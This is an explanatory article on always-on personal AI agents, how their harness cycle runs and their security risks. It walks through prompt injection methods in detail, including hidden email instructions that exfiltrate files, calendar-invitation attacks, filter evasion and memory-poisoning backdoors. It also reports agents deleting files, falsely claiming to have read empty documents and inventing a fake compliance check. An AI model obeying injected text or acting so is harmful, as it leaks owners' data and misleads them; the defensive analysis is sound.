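# Always-on personal AI agents: kill switches, activity logs and security risks

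## What an always-on personal agent is and how it runs

An always-on personal agent is a program built on a language model that keeps running between its owner's requests, even after the owner closes the app. It acts in the owner's accounts and apps, where it can read mail, move files, fill in web forms and send messages. The first to reach a large audience was OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published in November 2025. Perplexity, Google, Meta and OpenAI released similar commercial agents during 2026, and OpenAI's has been included in ChatGPT Plus, a consumer subscription, since 2 December.

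A chatbot works only when someone types to it, and its bad answers mostly do harm only if a person acts on them. An agent can act on its own bad answers. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, trace the difference to the agent's tools, a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next, and direct access to the operating system, meaning files, the command line and the browser. They point out that a sentence in plain English can end up as a command that runs on somebody's computer. For the owner, the more striking difference is probably timing. Axios, in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), described Meta's agent as more proactive and long-running than typical chatbots. In practice, this means it may be working when nobody has asked it for anything and nobody is looking.

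Suppose a freelance photographer sets up an agent to look after her inbox. When an invoice arrives, the agent should save it in her accounts folder and enter the amount in a spreadsheet. If the invoice is for less than $50 and comes from a company she has paid before, the agent should also pay it.

Existing products do most of this. A sample prompt in Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) has the agent audit the previous month's invoices in Gmail on the first of every month and draft cancellation emails for subscriptions. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication; his agent found the gap, prepared the invoice and held it until he approved. Payment is the newest part. Subscribers in the United States can now approve purchases by their agent through ChatGPT Wallet, according to *OpenAI brings its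 always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). The photographer's arrangement goes a little further because she wants small bills paid without being asked, which gives the same program text written by strangers and access to her money.

### One cycle, from trigger to result

The model inside an agent takes in text and produces text. It cannot keep track of time or open a mailbox, so the harness does this. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that feeds it text, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. OpenClaw's harness is the easiest to understand because its code and documentation are public. The commercial agents seem to follow the same pattern, though their makers publish fewer details.

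The always-on part of OpenClaw is the gateway, the server process that receives messages and passes them to the model and tools. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes it as a single long-lived process on each machine that holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and other chat services. The owner can start a cycle by sending a message through any of these. A trigger is a timer, a schedule or an event, such as new mail, that wakes the agent without a request from the owner.

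OpenClaw's timer is called the heartbeat. Every 30 minutes by default, the gateway sends the model a fixed message, which OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives in full. The instructions are to read a checklist file if there is one, follow it strictly, and reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. The harness discards that reply, so the owner never sees the uneventful checks. A sample checklist in the documentation has an inbox task due every half hour and a calendar task due every two hours. If the file is blank or no task is due, the harness skips the call to the model. If the file is missing, the model still runs and decides what to do.

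The agent can therefore wake as many as 48 times a day to check the photographer's inbox, and most of the time it presumably finds nothing to do. The checklist is an ordinary file in the agent's workspace, and the agent can rewrite it when told to. This makes it easy for her to add a task, but it also means that a program that reads strangers' email can edit its own instructions.

OpenClaw's scheduler runs inside the gateway and outside the model, according to its *Scheduled tasks* page, and keeps its list of jobs on disk so that a restart does not wipe them. An outside service can also start a run by sending OpenClaw an authenticated web request, known as a webhook. ChatGPT has had a similar feature since September. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe automations that start when something changes in a connected app, such as when new information arrives in a channel the user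 has asked ChatGPT to monitor. If an owner sets "new mail" as the trigger, the agent responds sooner than it would on any timer, but anyone who knows her email address can start a run.

Once awake, the harness assembles the text that the model will see. The model has access to the owner's history and a list of what it can do only if the harness includes them. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* ranks this step as the most consequential engineering decision in any such system. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the text combines a base set of instructions, the skills, some context files, and any settings for the particular run. A skill is an add-on of instructions and sometimes code that teaches an agent a task. Wang and colleagues say a typical skill contains a description that the agent uses to find it, the instructions themselves, and supporting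 material such as scripts or templates. The harness also draws on memory at this point. It keeps recent conversation in a small local database, and often keeps older preferences and facts in a second store that it can search by meaning.

For the photographer, the assembled text might include her rule about bills under $50, a skill for filing invoices, a remembered note that she has paid this print lab before, and the new email. The model receives all of this as text, and although the harness can label the source of each part, the model does not always follow those labels. Prompt injection is text placed in material the agent reads, which the model follows as if the agent's owner had written it. For example, someone could write in an invoice that the lab has changed banks and that the agent should update its records before paying.

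The harness then sends the text to the model. Providers measure and bill this traffic in tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one. The model can return a written reply or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details it needs, which the harness turns into an action, such as sending an email. To file the invoice, the model might name a "save file" tool and give the folder and file name.

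Nothing has happened yet at this point, so it is the natural place for a check. OpenClaw's harness compares the details of each call with the tool's schema, a formal description of the fields the tool expects and the type of value each one takes. This catches a payment with no amount but not a correctly formed payment to the wrong account, because the schema describes only the form of the request. Judging the content requires a further check. With an approval prompt, the owner allows or refuses a single action before it happens. With an automatic reviewer, a separate model makes that decision in the owner's place.

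If the call goes ahead, the harness runs it. It may do so inside a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. For an outside service such as Gmail or Slack, the call goes through a connector, which lets the agent read or act in that service. The connector needs a credential, which is a password, key or access token that lets the agent act in an account. The service generally cannot distinguish the photographer's requests from her agent's, because both come with a valid credential.

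The result goes back to the model as more text, and the model either requests another tool call or finishes. Wang and colleagues identify this alternation of reasoning and action, called ReAct, as one of the patterns OpenClaw supports. Processing a single invoice could easily take five rounds (open the attachment, save it, look up the supplier, add a row to the spreadsheet, pay). The attachment's contents reach the model only after the first round, so text from a stranger can arrive in the middle of a run as well as at the start. Some runs are far longer. By default, OpenClaw gives each attempt by a model 48 hours, and if that attempt times out and a backup model takes over, the backup gets another 48 hours. Time spent waiting for an approval does not count against the limit.

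When the run ends, the harness saves the transcript and anything added to memory for the next cycle. Most makers also keep an activity log of what the agent read, decided and did, for later review. An owner who sees something going wrong during a run needs a kill switch, which halts the agent immediately.

### On the owner's machine, in the maker's cloud, or both

The same cycle can run in different places, and the place determines a good deal of what the agent can touch.

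An agent on the owner's computer can in principle reach whatever the owner can reach from there. OpenClaw usually runs this way, with access to the files, the command line and the browser, although it can also run on a cloud server. Even when the harness runs locally, the model is usually a commercial one such as Claude or GPT in a provider's data centre, and the harness sends it the text of the photographer's emails each time it requests the next step. The text stays on the owner's hardware only if the model runs there too. Perplexity sells an agent that works like this, called Portable Computer. Geekzone's *Perplexity portable computer is now available on Windows* (2026) describes a version for PCs with suitable Nvidia graphics cards, which runs a mid-sized open model on the machine and asks for permission before sending anything to a larger model in the cloud.

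Google, Meta and OpenAI run their agents in the cloud. Gemini Spark runs on Google's servers and works directly with Gmail, Docs and Sheets. Meta gives each owner a dedicated virtual machine, a walled-off computer simulated in software on Meta's hardware. The virtual machine has its own browser and stores the owner's data and credentials. OpenAI's agents each have their own cloud computer, which the owner can open to see what the agent is doing. A cloud agent keeps working when the owner's laptop is shut. It can reach the open web and the accounts she has connected, but not the files on her laptop unless she gives it access.

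The drawback is that the maker holds the data. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises a later version that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the owner has, "so not even Meta can access it". This seems to imply that Meta could access the machines it launched with.

In late February 2026, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, told Fortune that tools like OpenClaw, which have broad access to files, passwords and settings, resembled malware in how easily they could damage or expose data. Goldman (2026), in *After months of quiet, Perplexity's CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*, reports that Srinivas proposed a locked-down cloud environment instead, which he presented as safer and more dependable. Two weeks later, however, the company announced Personal Computer, which runs on a Mac mini and has access to the owner's files and apps.

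Srinivas had a point about the disk, since an agent that runs in a data centre cannot delete the photographer's picture archive unless someone has linked the agent to her computer. But her correspondence and payment methods are in online accounts, and once she connects those, a cloud agent can misuse them just as badly as one on her desk. For this job, what she connects the agent to matters more than which computer it runs on.

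Perplexity's Personal Computer combines local and cloud computing. Software on the owner's machine handles local files and apps, while Perplexity's cloud service does the heavier computing. OpenAI's agents also combine the two if the owner lets them work on her laptop. This arrangement gives an agent the widest access, because it can read a private document on the disk and send it out through an online account.

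### The products so far

OpenClaw appeared on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay and had several other names before it got its present one at the end of January. By early March it had 247,000 stars, which are similar to bookmarks, on the code-hosting site GitHub. Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would take over the project. The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026.

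Perplexity announced Personal Computer on 11 March at a developer conference in San Francisco. The Next Web's *Perplexity turns your Mac mini into a 24/7 AI agent* (2026) lists Gmail, Slack, GitHub, Notion and Salesforce among the services the agent can watch for triggers. Perplexity first opened a waiting list, then released the product on 16 April for any Mac with a reasonably recent operating system. MacRumors' *Perplexity Launches Personal Computer for Mac* notes that the company recommends a Mac mini for people who want to run it around the clock. A Windows version followed on 28 July, as 林 (2026) reported in *Perplexity AI 助理進軍 Windows 平台 挑戰微軟搶攻企業生產力*.

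Google launched Gemini Spark in May and extended it to Australia from late July. Meta followed with Muse on 8 September, in the United States only, and OpenAI with Dots on 29 September. Anthropic released a competing agent, Claude Duet, as a research preview on 21 October. Dots were at first limited to the more expensive ChatGPT plans and unavailable to individual subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. On 2 December, OpenAI extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide, including in those regions, and changed the default from off to on for companies on the Enterprise plan (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Neither Muse nor Duet had reached European consumers by 3 December, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (2026).

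| Agent | First release | Where it runs | What it connects to | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | November 2025 | The owner's computer or a cloud server | Files, command line and browser on that machine; WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and other chat apps; whatever its skills add | Anyone; the software is free and open source |
| Personal Computer (Perplexity) | April 2026 | The owner's Mac or Windows PC together with Perplexity's cloud | Local files and apps; Gmail, Slack, GitHub, Notion, Salesforce | Max subscribers; on Windows also Enterprise Max (as of July 2026) |
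| Gemini Spark (Google) | May 2026 | Google's cloud | Gmail, Docs, Sheets and other Google apps | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, in English (as of July 2026) |
| Muse (Meta) | September 2026 | Meta's cloud, on one virtual machine per owner | Email and other apps the owner links; the web, through its own browser | US launch, with a free tier; not yet open to consumers in Europe (3 December 2026) |
| Dots (OpenAI) | September 2026 | OpenAI's cloud; also the owner's laptop, with permission | More than 4,000 apps through plugins | Plus, Pro and Business subscribers worldwide; on by default in Enterprise (2 December 2026) |

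### Two criticisms

Perplexity advertised a kill switch and an activity log when it announced Personal Computer, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's "Personal Computer" promises a tireless AI agent for $200 a month*. The article also reported that agent systems in general faced sharp criticism over their resource demands and security vulnerabilities. Chinese regulators raised both objections that month when they moved to restrict the use of OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing excessive energy use, leaks and unauthorised deletion of data.

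OpenAI's own statements partly support the complaint about resources. A chatbot uses computing power when somebody asks it something, whereas an agent on a timer uses it all day, because each cycle calls the model again. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) recalls asking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, why only Pro subscribers could have Dots at launch. Altman answered that the feature was compute-intensive and that a limited rollout would also teach the company how people used it. Two months later, OpenAI credited efficiency improvements for the wider release. The computing demand was therefore heavy enough for OpenAI to ration the product, and it has since eased, though OpenAI has not said by how much.

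Security is the harder of the two problems because the risky features are the ones people want. The photographer's agent is useful to her because it reads whatever arrives and can act on it with her credentials. Some of the remedies also make the first problem worse. An automatic reviewer, for example, is another model that uses tokens each time it checks an action. Approval prompts use less computing but take more of the owner's attention, which she hoped to save by getting an agent. All of these checks come fairly late in the cycle, after the model has read the stranger's email.

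## Prompt injection and tampered memory

The harness assembles the photographer's rules and the stranger's email into one stream of tokens for the model. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) traces prompt injection to this arrangement. Models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but they will follow instructions from anyone whose text reaches them, and they cannot reliably rank those instructions by source.

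Willison, a programmer, named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which someone types a database command into a web form where a name or address belongs. If the website pastes the entry into its own command, the database runs both. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents have no such separation, because for a language model "instructions are data".

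Developers use special markers to show the model where the owner's message begins and where a tool's output begins, and they train the model to give the owner's words more weight. But the markers are tokens like the rest of the text, and the model treats them differently only because of its training. Wang and colleagues describe attacks in which forged markers make an outsider's text pass for the owner's message or a tool's output. A harness can strip out exact copies of the markers, but it would struggle to catch everything that resembles them.

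Even with better markers, an agent would still have to decide which emailed requests to act on. Most business email consists of requests, so an agent that ignored every request from outside would be useless as a bookkeeper. It has to act on the print lab's invoice and ignore a thief's. The two may use the same words, and human bookkeepers fall for false invoices too.

Security testers call a prompt injection direct when the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect when it arrives in an email, web page or file. Indirect injection is the main risk for the owner of a personal agent, because strangers usually can't type into her chat but anyone can send her a message. Jailbreaking is a different problem, in which the user tries to persuade the model to break its developer's rules.

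### From a hostile email to a leaked file

Suppose a thief wants the photographer's tax return. He sends her a fake wedding enquiry. Far below the signature, where she is unlikely to scroll, he adds a passage for any software that reads the message. It describes a few extra steps as a normal part of answering the enquiry.

The new email starts the agent, and the harness gives the model the whole message, including the part she would never have seen. If the model follows the instructions in that part, it makes one tool call to search her files and another to open the tax return. The agent makes calls like these every day. Once the model has the contents of the file, a final call sends them to the thief. This call could send an email, or it could open a web page on the thief's server with the text in the address, which the server records. The agent then drafts a polite reply about the wedding,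 and the run ends normally.

The thief took the data without breaking into anything. Each tool call was correctly formed, so it passed the harness's schema check, and her mail and storage services accepted the agent's valid credentials. A flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, allowed a similar kind of theft. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes it as a way to extract data without any user interaction.

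Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and the ability to send data out. An agent with all three is open to data theft, and removing any one of them closes this route. For example, an agent that can read a tax return but cannot send anything out could still mishandle it locally but could not leak it.

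An inbox agent meets all three conditions almost by definition. The owner's mail is private, strangers write much of it, and answering it means sending messages. Always-on agents also tend to collect connectors over time, and each new one is likely to add to at least one of the three. Someone waiting for a chatbot's answer might notice it doing something strange, but nobody is watching when an agent handles new mail at three in the morning. Even an owner who looked might see nothing odd, because a successful attack can stay hidden from the user, as Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note. They ran a large public contest in indirect prompt injection with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government testing bodies in the United States and Britain.

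The third condition is the easiest to underestimate, because almost any contact with the internet can carry information out. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on the ordinary Claude chatbot. Anthropic had guarded against the trick with the web address by limiting Claude to addresses that the user had typed or that had come up in a search, but Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by clicking through them. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic closed the gap. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval only to the user's own inbox, but images in those messages loaded from outside servers when the user opened them, and the requests for the images carried the data to those servers.

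The three conditions describe data theft, but an agent can do other damage when only some of them are met. To get a false invoice paid, a thief needs an agent that reads the email he sends and can move money, and he does not need to see any private files.

### PleaseFix: a calendar invitation in Perplexity's browser

Zenity, a security company, carried out the whole chain against Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. Comet is separate from Personal Computer, but it also reads outside content and acts in the owner's accounts. The attack in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* begins with a calendar invitation to a job interview. The visible part looks ordinary, but below a long stretch of blank lines, the researchers put text that imitated a button on the page and text in the format Comet uses for its internal reminders.

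When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent went to the researchers' website instead. Instructions there described the next steps as a treasure hunt and led the agent through the folders on the user's computer to a file of passwords. It opened the file and sent out the contents by requesting a web address that included them. Comet displayed a warning after the data had been sent in one version of the attack, but displayed none in another version that ran in the background.

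Zenity Labs calls the technique intent collision, meaning that the agent merges the user's request and the attacker's into one plan. It also calls the attack zero-click, which is not quite accurate because the user still had to ask for help with the invitation. The attack would not need that request if an always-on agent had standing instructions to manage the calendar.

Zenity sells protection for agents and so has an interest in alarming results, but Perplexity reproduced this one and classified it as critical. Trail of Bits, another security firm, found similar attacks when it audited Comet. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how an attacker could use Comet's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching its history to extract private data from accounts where the user was logged in.

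A second attack in the series targeted the password manager 1Password, which Comet users can install as an extension. In Zenity Labs' test setup, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and signed in to the user's vault automatically. The agent opened the vault, revealed a stored password and sent it out. In a longer version, it changed the password for the whole account and took the recovery key. Two-factor login would have stopped the attacker from taking over the account, but not the agent from reading passwords in a vault that was already open.

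Zenity reported the file attack to Perplexity on 22 October 2025. Perplexity added a block to the browser's code that stops the agent from opening local files, whatever the model decides. The researchers praised this fix, which is sturdier than asking the model to be careful, but it took more than one attempt. According to The Decoder, they got around the first patch by writing the file's address in a different form, and Perplexity shipped a second fix in February 2026. Zenity confirmed on 13 February that the original attack no longer worked. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports a second way past the block, through another variation on the address, which is a risk with any block that relies on a list of forbidden addresses.

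Perplexity and 1Password responded to the password attack with softer measures. Perplexity improved its detection of injected text, made the agent ask for confirmation more often, and let users block it from chosen websites. 1Password added settings that turn off automatic sign-in and require the user's consent before the extension fills in a password. Zenity Labs judged that the two 1Password settings together would have prevented the attack. When Zenity published, these settings and Perplexity's site blocking were off by default, so they protected only users who already knew about the problem.

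Zenity has since extended PleaseFix, its name for this family of attacks, to the browser agents of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The case closest to the photographer's involved Claude in Chrome. The researchers needed only one hostile email and an ordinary request to summarise the inbox to copy the victim's Gmail, share the entire Google Drive and take over the victim's Slack, X and Claude accounts. Zenity reports that the attack worked even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting.

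### Instructions that stay in memory

An injection normally lasts only as long as the run in which the model reads it, but it lasts longer if the agent saves the instruction to memory. The hostile email might describe some new fact or preference as worth remembering, and the agent uses its memory tool to save it. Days later, even if the photographer has deleted the email, the harness searches memory for notes relevant to a new task, finds the planted one and gives it to the model along with her real preferences. The note no longer shows that a stranger wrote it, so the model has even less basis for rejecting it than when the email arrived.

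A false note about one supplier would be enough to exploit her payment rule, because the agent relies partly on memory to know which companies she has paid before. The thief could then send invoices for $45, each of which would satisfy the rule as she wrote it.

OpenClaw, once called Clawdbot, keeps its memory as ordinary text files in the agent's workspace. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*, warn that injected instructions can be saved in these files and carry over from one session to the next. Ying and colleagues describe a slower method, in which an attacker uses several turns of conversation to get the agent to record a rule, such as running a certain script whenever a certain website comes up. They call this a soft backdoor because the rule does nothing until the right topic appears, perhaps during an unrelated task. The heartbeat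 checklist is an even more convenient place to hide an instruction, because the agent can rewrite it and consults it all day.

Attacks can also spread through memory. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, list cases in which planted text moves between chat channels, or between users on a shared installation. OpenClaw has had at least one such flaw. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) cites an official advisory from February 2026 about text leaking between sessions, which let outsiders inject instructions.

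Attackers can use browser history for the same purpose. In an attack that Zenity calls HistoryFixing, a single click plants false entries in the history, and the agent later treats them as facts about the user. The entries remain until the user manually clears the history. Using such entries, the researchers got Google's browser agent to delete live servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account and OpenAI's to add the attacker to a private code repository.

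Two observations by Hu and colleagues suggest that what an agent has saved in memory can strongly affect its behavior. When they told OpenClaw only to protect the environment, it deleted some of the files in its workspace. They attribute this to the ambiguity of "environment" and to the agent's memory of earlier file-handling tasks, which probably led it to interpret the word as the computer's environment rather than the planet's. They also found that OpenClaw sometimes claimed to have read documents that were empty, and that saving an instruction to put honesty before finishing the task made this much rarer. An attacker who gets a sentence into the same memory file has as much influence over the agent as an owner who uses it to improve the agent.

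OpenClaw's memory files are plain text, so she can at least open and read them. But she would need a reason to check them, and even then a false note about a supplier would look much like a true one.

### How often attacks succeed

In an early audit of OpenClaw's behaviour, Hu and colleagues ran the agent on 34 test cases in six areas of risk, using the Chinese model MiniMax M2.1 and no sandbox. When an action needed a real account, the agent wrote it to a file instead of carrying it out. An automated judge and human reviewers went through the full record of each run and agreed on every case. OpenClaw behaved safely in 58.9% of cases overall and in 57% of those on prompt injection and jailbreaks.

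That 57% has received more attention than the evidence justifies. The published percentages are consistent with four safe runs out of seven, so a single different outcome would have moved the figure by 14 points. The only published example from this category is also a jailbreak by the agent's own user rather than an email attack. The user asks the agent to pose as a bank employee and invent a compliance check to explain a late payment, and the agent complies. The audit shows that OpenClaw with this model was easily led into unsafe behavior, but it gives little idea of how often an attack through a stranger's email would succeed.

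*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports a larger test, with 205 attack cases and two other models. The results depended on both the model and the type of attack. With GPT-5.4 mini, OpenClaw stopped all 12 attempts to make it execute hostile code. With Kimi K2.5, four of 14 attempts to steal credentials succeeded, as did six of 28 attacks that were disguised, for example by encoding. With both models, OpenClaw was weak when it took in outside content, which is when an injection enters, and when it updated its stored state, which is when the injection becomes permanent.

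Both studies used models that are now well behind the best. Newer figures come mainly from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Many of the tests of Anthropic's models come from Gray Swan, a security firm that lets an attacker try the same target repeatedly. The Decoder covered two of the cards, in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and VentureBeat covered the two in between. OpenAI separates direct from indirect attacks. Its results appear in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), in the German consultancy ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and in the article by Cross.

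| Model | Test of indirect injection | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% at one attempt; 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent that operates a computer screen | 17.8% at one attempt; 78.6% within 200 (57.1% with safeguards) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding agent, one attempt | 7.03% (2.09% with safeguards) | VentureBeat |
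| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests on agents | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacks through documents and other content | 8.5% | ctsd |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | 2.87% | Cross |

The rows are hard to compare because a model's score depends heavily on the test. Opus 5 scored 0% in the browser and 2.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark, but ctsd gives it 4.8% in the comparison where GPT-6 Astra scored 8.5%. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts when it could only write code in a restricted setting, but did much worse when it could operate a screen. An inbox agent that opens attachments and web pages is probably closer to the screen test.

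OpenAI's direct-attack scores can mislead here because they cover only injections that arrive through the chat. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of those, but its failure rate for text hidden in outside content was almost 300 times as high.

A failure rate of 3% or even 0.1% may still seem small. How small it is in practice depends on how many hostile messages arrive. Let p be the chance that one of them succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and if the messages are independent of one another, the chance that all of n messages fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

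1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each hostile message has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, an agent that receives 200 in a year, or fewer than four a week, has about an 18% chance that at least one succeeds. At the same rate, the chance reaches 50% after 693 messages. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, it reaches 25% after ten. Hu and colleagues apply the same formula to an agent's ordinary work and find that if 5% of tasks end unsafely, an agent that performs 50 tasks has a better than 92% chance of at least one bad outcome.

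Real attacks are not independent, so the formula overstates the risk from a thief who keeps targeting one person. For Opus 4.5, where one attempt succeeds 4.7% of the time, the formula predicts a 38% chance of success within ten attempts and 99% within 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. A model that has resisted fifty versions of an attack is probably good at resisting that attack, so the fifty-first attempt adds less risk than the first did.

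An attacker can test an attack on his own accounts before using it on anyone else. Zenity Labs set up two accounts, one as attacker and one as victim, and revised the invitation until it worked reliably across many ordinary requests. After that, a single copy would have been enough for a real target. An attacker who doesn't need a particular victim can also target many people. If he sends one email to each of 100,000 owners' agents and it works 0.1% of the time, he can expect about 100 successes.

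### Training and filters

Developers' first defense against prompt injection is to train the model to resist it. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red to find injections that work, so that it can train its models against them. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in an internal copy of the contest arena from Dziemian and colleagues, compared with 13% for human testers. Training against GPT-Red exposes a model to far more attacks than people could write. The result also suggests that success rates measured with human attackers alone may understate the risk, because thieves can automate their attacks too.

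Resistance to prompt injection seems to be improving. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate at which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In June 2026, Willison (2026) described a public challenge to extract a secret from an email assistant running an older model, Opus 4.6. The assistant's written rules prohibited revealing credentials, changing its own files or running commands in response to an email. About 6,000 attempts failed. Willison took this as a sign that the AI labs' training works, but he still would not deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

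The owner gives up little for this protection. The likely drawback is a model so wary that it ignores genuine requests, such as a supplier's real change of bank, and attack rates alone do not show how often that happens. Training also doesn't guarantee protection. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. PromptArmor, which sells security assessments of AI products, tests models on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's recent Gemini 4 Carbon.

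A second line of defence is a filter, usually another model, that looks for injected instructions in incoming content or for suspicious actions before the agent takes them. The safeguards in the table give an idea of the benefit. They reduced successful attacks by about 70% for Opus 4.8 as a coding agent, but by only about a quarter for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, after 200 attempts. The checks take computing time, and false alarms hold up legitimate emails.

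Filters have the same weakness as the model they protect, because both judge text that an attacker can rewrite. Zenity Labs mixed Hebrew, English and storytelling in its instructions to Comet because this made the filters less likely to recognise the instructions. Jin and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past 12 defences by adapting to each one, with success rates above 90% for most. Willison objects to vendors who advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which he considers "very much a failing grade" in web security. Attackers can try again after failing, and their attempts, unlike accidents, concentrate on whatever gap remains.

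The best recent result for a filter comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose auto mode uses an automatic reviewer. In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it on 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three current models. Willison hoped the claim was right but wanted more independent confirmation. He also suggested an attack that he thought no reviewer would catch, in which ordinary-looking software installation instructions tell the agent to fetch some data first, using a malicious helper program.

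The test's 720 failed attempts are strong evidence that the success rate is low, but they don't establish that it is low enough for an agent that reads strangers' mail all year. If the true rate were 0.4%, a run of 720 failures would still occur about one time in 18, and the photographer's 200 hostile messages would have a 55% chance of at least one success.

### Keeping commands away from data

Some researchers have borrowed the long-standing defense against SQL injection and tried to separate commands from data outside the model. The best-known design is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). Willison called it a promising new direction.

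CaMeL uses two models. The first receives only the owner's request, not the email, and writes a short program to carry it out. For the photographer, the program would find the new invoice, extract the supplier and the amount, save the file and add a row to the spreadsheet. The second model reads the invoice and returns the supplier and the amount to the program. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the invoice can at worst make it return a wrong value.

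A wrong value, such as a false account number, can still do harm. To limit this, CaMeL runs the program in a special interpreter that tracks where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies rules written in ordinary code. Malicious text can't persuade it to ignore those rules, because it doesn't interpret natural language. A rule might allow an account number from an email to go into the spreadsheet, but not into a payment unless the owner confirms it.

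In tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted injections, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also used nearly three times as many tokens. Seven points is a modest loss for a guarantee, but the guarantee depends on the quality of the rules, which somebody has to write for every tool. The design also suits tasks that the owner can specify in advance. If she tells the agent to read her mail and deal with whatever comes up, the first model cannot write the program, because the steps depend on messages it isn't allowed to read. Much of the appeal of an always-on agent is handling open-ended requests like that.

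Microsoft's FIDES system also controls where information may flow. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as a deterministic defence, meaning it does not depend on a model's judgement.

Meta proposed a simpler approach, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025, almost a year before it released Muse. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session: it processes input that may be hostile, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised through approval prompts or some other reliable check.

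Meta's list resembles Willison's, but its third property is wider because it covers changing things as well as sending data out, so it includes the false invoice. An agent with only two of the properties can still cause trouble. For example, an agent with no access to anything private could read a hostile web page and then post something damaging in its owner's name. The rule is a design principle, and its benefit depends on how strictly designers apply it. Meta gave no measured attack rate for it.

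Applied strictly, it would rule out the photographer's current arrangement. She could let the agent read only mail from suppliers she has approved, but then it would miss new clients, and a hacked supplier could still send an injection. She could restrict its ways of sending data out, as OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode partly does for ChatGPT by limiting network requests, but she would lose some of the features that depend on them. Or she could split the work between one session that reads the mail and lists the bills and another that pays them. The second session must then treat the list as untrusted too, because it is partly based on strangers' emails. In the simplest version, she checks the list herself once a week and approves the payments together. She would then do a small part of the bookkeeping again, and her suppliers would wait a few days longer for their money.

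## Software flaws, exposed servers and malicious add-ons

Training, filters and split sessions all depend on the harness working as its designers intended. But the harness is ordinary software, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it doesn't need to fool the model. OpenClaw is the best-documented case, because its code is public and many security researchers have read it.

### One click: CVE-2026-25253

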